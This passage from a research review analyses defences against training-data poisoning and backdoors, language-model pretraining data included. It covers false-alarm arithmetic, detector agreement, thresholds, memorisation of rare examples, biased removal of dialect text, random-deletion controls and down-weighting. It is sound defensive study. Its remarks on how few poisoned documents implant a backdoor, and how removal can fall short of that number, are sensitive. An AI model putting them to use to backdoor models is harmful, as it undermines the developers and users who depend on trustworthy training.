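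The trade-off was much weaker for an attacker who controlled the training process and could change the model's parameters directly. This attacker still succeeded at least 75% of the time after repair, with an AUROC of 66% or less.

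## False alarms, rare clean data and the choice of threshold

When poison is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-positive rate is very low. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset contained 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if we assume 1,000 tokens per document.

### 250 documents in 260 million

Suppose a detector finds all 250. Its precision then depends only on its false-positive rate.

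| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,600,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 260,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 26,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 2,600 | 9% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 260 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be a good result in most published experiments, only about one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate has to be about one in a million. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method for tracing poisoned text removed just 0.02% of the clean examples, but the same rate here would produce 52,000 false alarms.

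The effect also appears in small datasets. Pal and colleagues' detector found every poisoned image in a CIFAR-10 dataset with 10% poison and flagged 15.6% of the clean ones, a precision of about 42%. Against another attack, with 0.3% poison, it found 90% of the poisoned images and flagged 12% of the clean ones, so precision was only about 2% despite the lower false-positive rate.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

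A defender could flag a document only if two detectors both flag it. Suppose each has 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, both will flag

250 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 160 poisoned documents

and

260,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 260 clean ones.

Precision rises from 0.08% for one detector to 38% for the pair. The 90 poisoned documents that remain might be too few to implant the gibberish backdoor, which failed with 100.

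Independence means that a false alarm from one detector doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Independence is implausible if both detectors tend to flag rare documents. Suppose 1% of the clean documents, or 2.6 million, are unusual, and all the false alarms come from this group. Each detector then flags 10% of the group. Even if their false alarms are independent within the group, they will both flag the same 1% of it. That is 26,000 clean documents, and precision falls to 0.6%.

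Two methods for finding neglected groups in a dataset show how large the overlap can be. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Waterbirds with 1% backdoor poison added. Waterbirds is a set of 4,795 training pictures in which water birds rarely appear on land. Just Train Twice selects the examples that a simple first model misclassifies, while GEORGE clusters the embeddings and selects the smallest cluster. Both are meant to give rare examples more weight in training, but they rely on loss and clustering, as many poison detectors do. The last column of the table gives the smallest overlap consistent with the other two columns.

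| Group | Selected by Just Train Twice | Selected by GEORGE | Selected by both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Water birds on land | 94.6% | 93.4% | 88% |
| Common groups | 5.0% | 12.5% | 0% |

Requiring two detectors to agree could remove nearly all the false alarms among common pictures, but together they would still flag at least 88% of the clean pictures of water birds on land. A second detector helps more if it uses different evidence, such as an example's influence on a known bad output. A defender can run both detectors on trusted data and count how often they flag the same example, instead of assuming their false alarms are independent.

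### Setting a threshold without knowing the poison fraction

Suppose poisoned examples get a score s with frequency f_poison(s), and clean examples get it with frequency f_clean(s). An example with that score is more likely to be poisoned than clean only if

f_poison(s) ÷ f_clean(s) > (1 − ε) ÷ ε.

If 1% of the examples are poisoned, a score has to be 99 times as common among poisoned examples as among clean ones before an example with that score is as likely to be poisoned as clean. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 million, it has to be about a million times as common. The right threshold therefore depends on the poison fraction, which only the attacker knows. If missing a poisoned document is 1,000 times as bad as losing a clean one, the defender can divide the required ratio by 1,000, but most flags will then be wrong.

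Some detectors avoid choosing a threshold by removing a fixed quota of training examples. Qi and colleagues ran four detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, which shows how such rules affect a clean dataset.

| Detector | What it removes | Clean images removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 92.0% |
| Spectral signatures | A quota from every class | 15.0% | 90.9% |
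| SPECTRE | A quota from the most suspicious class | 1.5% | 91.6% |
| Activation clustering | Any cluster with under 35% of its class | 0% | 92.0% |
| SCAn | Suspicious images in classes above a fixed score | 0% | 92.0% |

The 15% and 1.5% figures differ because SPECTRE removes 15% of only the highest-scoring class, and each of CIFAR-10's ten equal classes is a tenth of the dataset. Some class always has the highest score, so SPECTRE removes images even when there is no poison. Activation clustering and SCAn don't always remove images, but activation clustering also flagged nothing for four of the eight attacks in the same study, so the absence of an alarm isn't strong evidence that data is clean.

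Quotas also make detectors look more precise when the researchers know how much poison there is. The main tests with 150 poisoned images set the quota at 1.5 times the true number, or 225. If SPECTRE finds all the poison, it removes only 75 clean images, about 0.15% of the dataset, which fits the reported figure of 0.2%. A defender who guessed that there were 1,500 poisoned images would have set a quota of 2,250 and, with the same ranking, removed about 2,100 clean images.

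The number of classes also affects how many clean images are lost. At a poison fraction of 0.3%, spectral signatures removed about 4% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 but 18% of those in GTSRB, which has 43 classes. The method appears to remove the same number of images from every class, so the rarest traffic signs would lose the largest share.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain even when a detector has a built-in threshold. The detector from Pal and colleagues flags any image with a score above zero. It flagged 10% to 16% of the clean images in CIFAR-10, but only 0.3% to 0.6% of those in two datasets with more classes.

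With trusted data, a defender can choose a threshold by its false-positive rate without knowing the poison fraction. But confirming a very low rate takes a lot of data. If a detector flags none of m trusted documents, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3 ÷ m, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trusted documents. The limit applies only to documents like the trusted ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues point out that some recent defences use trusted sets of 10 to 1,000 examples, which are unlikely to include enough from rare groups.

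### Why one rare example can matter

Removing a clean example usually does little harm if thousands of similar ones remain, but it can do more if the example is rare. Feldman (2019) explains why in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, show different species from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the data a "long tail". A model may be unable to label a subpopulation correctly until it has been trained on at least one example from it.

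Suppose a dataset of 50,000 pictures contains two that are each the only example of their subpopulation. One subpopulation makes up one in 50,000 of all pictures, and the other makes up one in 50 million. Learning the first should help with about one future picture in 50,000, while learning the second is almost useless. Nothing in the data distinguishes them, because each appears once, so a model has to memorise both to get the benefit of the first.

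Each such example contributes very little, but there can be many of them. Feldman calculated the effect for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible model, whose error rate is about 15% if there are ten equally common classes.

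He defines memorisation as

memorisation(i) = P(model labels example i correctly, trained with it) − P(same, trained without it).

Memorisation is self-influence measured by accuracy instead of loss, so a defender who deletes every example with high self-influence will also delete rare examples that the model can learn only by memorising them.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training thousands of models on random 70% subsets of standard image datasets. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of them depended this strongly on only one training image.

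They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Nearly all the loss of accuracy was therefore on images that resembled the removed ones. Some of the pairs were near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100 and exaggerate the benefit of memorisation. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 40 percentage points, and most of those were similar pictures from different sources.

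Memorised examples also include many useless ones. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations during training. A poisoned example can look like either of these. Another survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), describes an experiment in which removing the neurons associated with memorisation stopped networks from fitting noisy examples but also made them generalise less well. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

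### Whose examples get removed

Text filters already remove some people's writing much more often than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a web dataset whose creators had discarded every page containing a word from a blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents that an automatic classifier labeled as African American English and 32% of those labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labeled as White-aligned English.

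More elaborate filters have a similar bias. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality in *Data Caricatures*, and most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered dataset and 0.0009% in one that kept only educational text, although the two datasets also differed in other ways. These figures are rough because they rely on a classifier. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had labeled that way.

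A perplexity filter for poison could have the same bias as these filters, although they aren't designed to detect poison. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that developers often use Wikipedia, books and news as their standard for good text, which is a judgement about whose language to include. A reference model trained on such text would probably give unfamiliar dialects a high perplexity. In Wu and colleagues' tests, clean tweets had about nine times the median perplexity of clean exam questions, so a single threshold for a mixed dataset would remove far more tweets than exam questions.

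Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested the poisoning defence EPIc on images. EPIc repeatedly drops training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. It removed almost all the poison, but it removed the rarest clean group at a similar rate. The clearest effect was on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rarest group was blond men. The researchers compared ordinary EPIc with a version forced to keep every clean picture of a blond man, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst.

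| | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EPIc | 94.0% | 40.5% | 0.1% |
| EPIc, keeping all blond men | 93.9% | 54.8% | 0.3% |

Removing the blond men gave almost no extra protection, and the harm did not show in overall accuracy. On Waterbirds the gaps were only 3 to 7 percentage points, and the evidence is weaker because results varied so much between the three runs.

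The same study proves that, under certain conditions, a mislabelled poisoned example nearly always has a higher loss than a clean example from any group. The researchers present this as a problem for methods that give high-loss examples more weight. It would help a poison detector, because a high enough threshold could separate poisoned examples from clean ones. But the conditions are strict. For 95% certainty, the standard deviation of the model's probabilities within each group can't exceed about 8% of the gap between the group averages.

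One possible remedy is to compare each example only with others from its own group. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) looks for outliers within each subgroup of each class, then retrains without them and checks accuracy and fairness on clean validation data. This requires group labels, which many datasets lack. Combining a poisoning defence with a fairness method is less reliable. In *FR-Train* (2020), cleaning the data before fairness training sometimes lowered both accuracy and fairness. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that defence settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many rare examples for the fairness method to work.

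### Comparing each removal with a random one

Deleting data changes a model even if the detector chose the examples no better than chance. Accuracy usually falls because the model has less to learn from. Random deletion also removes some poison. If an attack uses 110 poisoned documents and needs more than 100, deleting a random 15% of the dataset will leave about 94 and probably stop the attack. Without a random-deletion control, a useless detector would appear to have worked.

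The control is a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. Feldman and Zhang used this control on ImageNet. Removing the 32% of training images with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. Most of the loss therefore came from having less data, and only about 0.8 points came from the choice of images.

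Pal and colleagues report no such control. After they removed the images their detector flagged in CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. When Qi and colleagues tested spectral signatures, the method removed 15% of the clean images and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Pal and colleagues' detector may have picked clean images that were especially important for accuracy. But they also used a different network and trained it without data augmentation, which could make it more sensitive to losing data. Removing the same number of clean images at random would help distinguish between these explanations.

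A random baseline should remove the same number of examples as the detector, from the same classes. When SPECTRE filtered the unpoisoned CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, but each run removed images from only one of the ten classes. If all the harm fell on that class, its accuracy dropped by about 4 points. Retraining is noisy, so the model should be retrained several times on each filtered dataset. Accuracy should also be reported separately for rare groups where labels exist.

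### Review, deletion or a lower weight

Suppose a detector has flagged the 250 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The 420 documents flagged by two independent detectors would take seven hours, while the 26,160 flagged by two detectors that both react to rarity would take about 11 weeks.

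Human reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who recognised all the poison but wrongly rejected 1% of the clean documents would discard 2,600 of them, ten times the number of poisoned ones. Reviewers may also miss clean-label or fluent poison. Grouping the flagged documents by source or by a shared phrase would reduce the work, because a reviewer could judge many similar documents together.

Automatic deletion takes almost no labour, and losing 260,000 documents shrinks the dataset by only 0.1%. A precision of 0.1% might therefore be acceptable if the false alarms were spread evenly, but they could fall mostly on one group. The classifier that Deas and colleagues used found about 280,000 African American Language documents among the 365 million in C4. The same share of 260 million documents would be about 200,000, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could delete all of them.

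The defender can also keep the flagged documents and multiply their loss by a weight below 1, so that each affects training less. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates, which suggests that this could help, although they didn't test weights on individual examples. There is stronger evidence that increasing the weight of poisoned examples helps an attack. When Just Train Twice gave extra weight to hard examples in CelebA, the attack success rate was 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prevented the method from giving extra weight to the poison.

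Giving flagged documents a lower weight wastes less clean data than deleting them, but it saves no training time, and the model may no longer learn a rare clean example. The weight is also as hard to choose as a threshold. If the defender sets it to the probability that a flagged document is clean, at a precision of 0.1% every flagged document gets a weight of 0.999, and the poison keeps almost all its effect. To weaken the backdoor, the defender has to choose a much lower weight, even though nearly all the documents it affects are clean.
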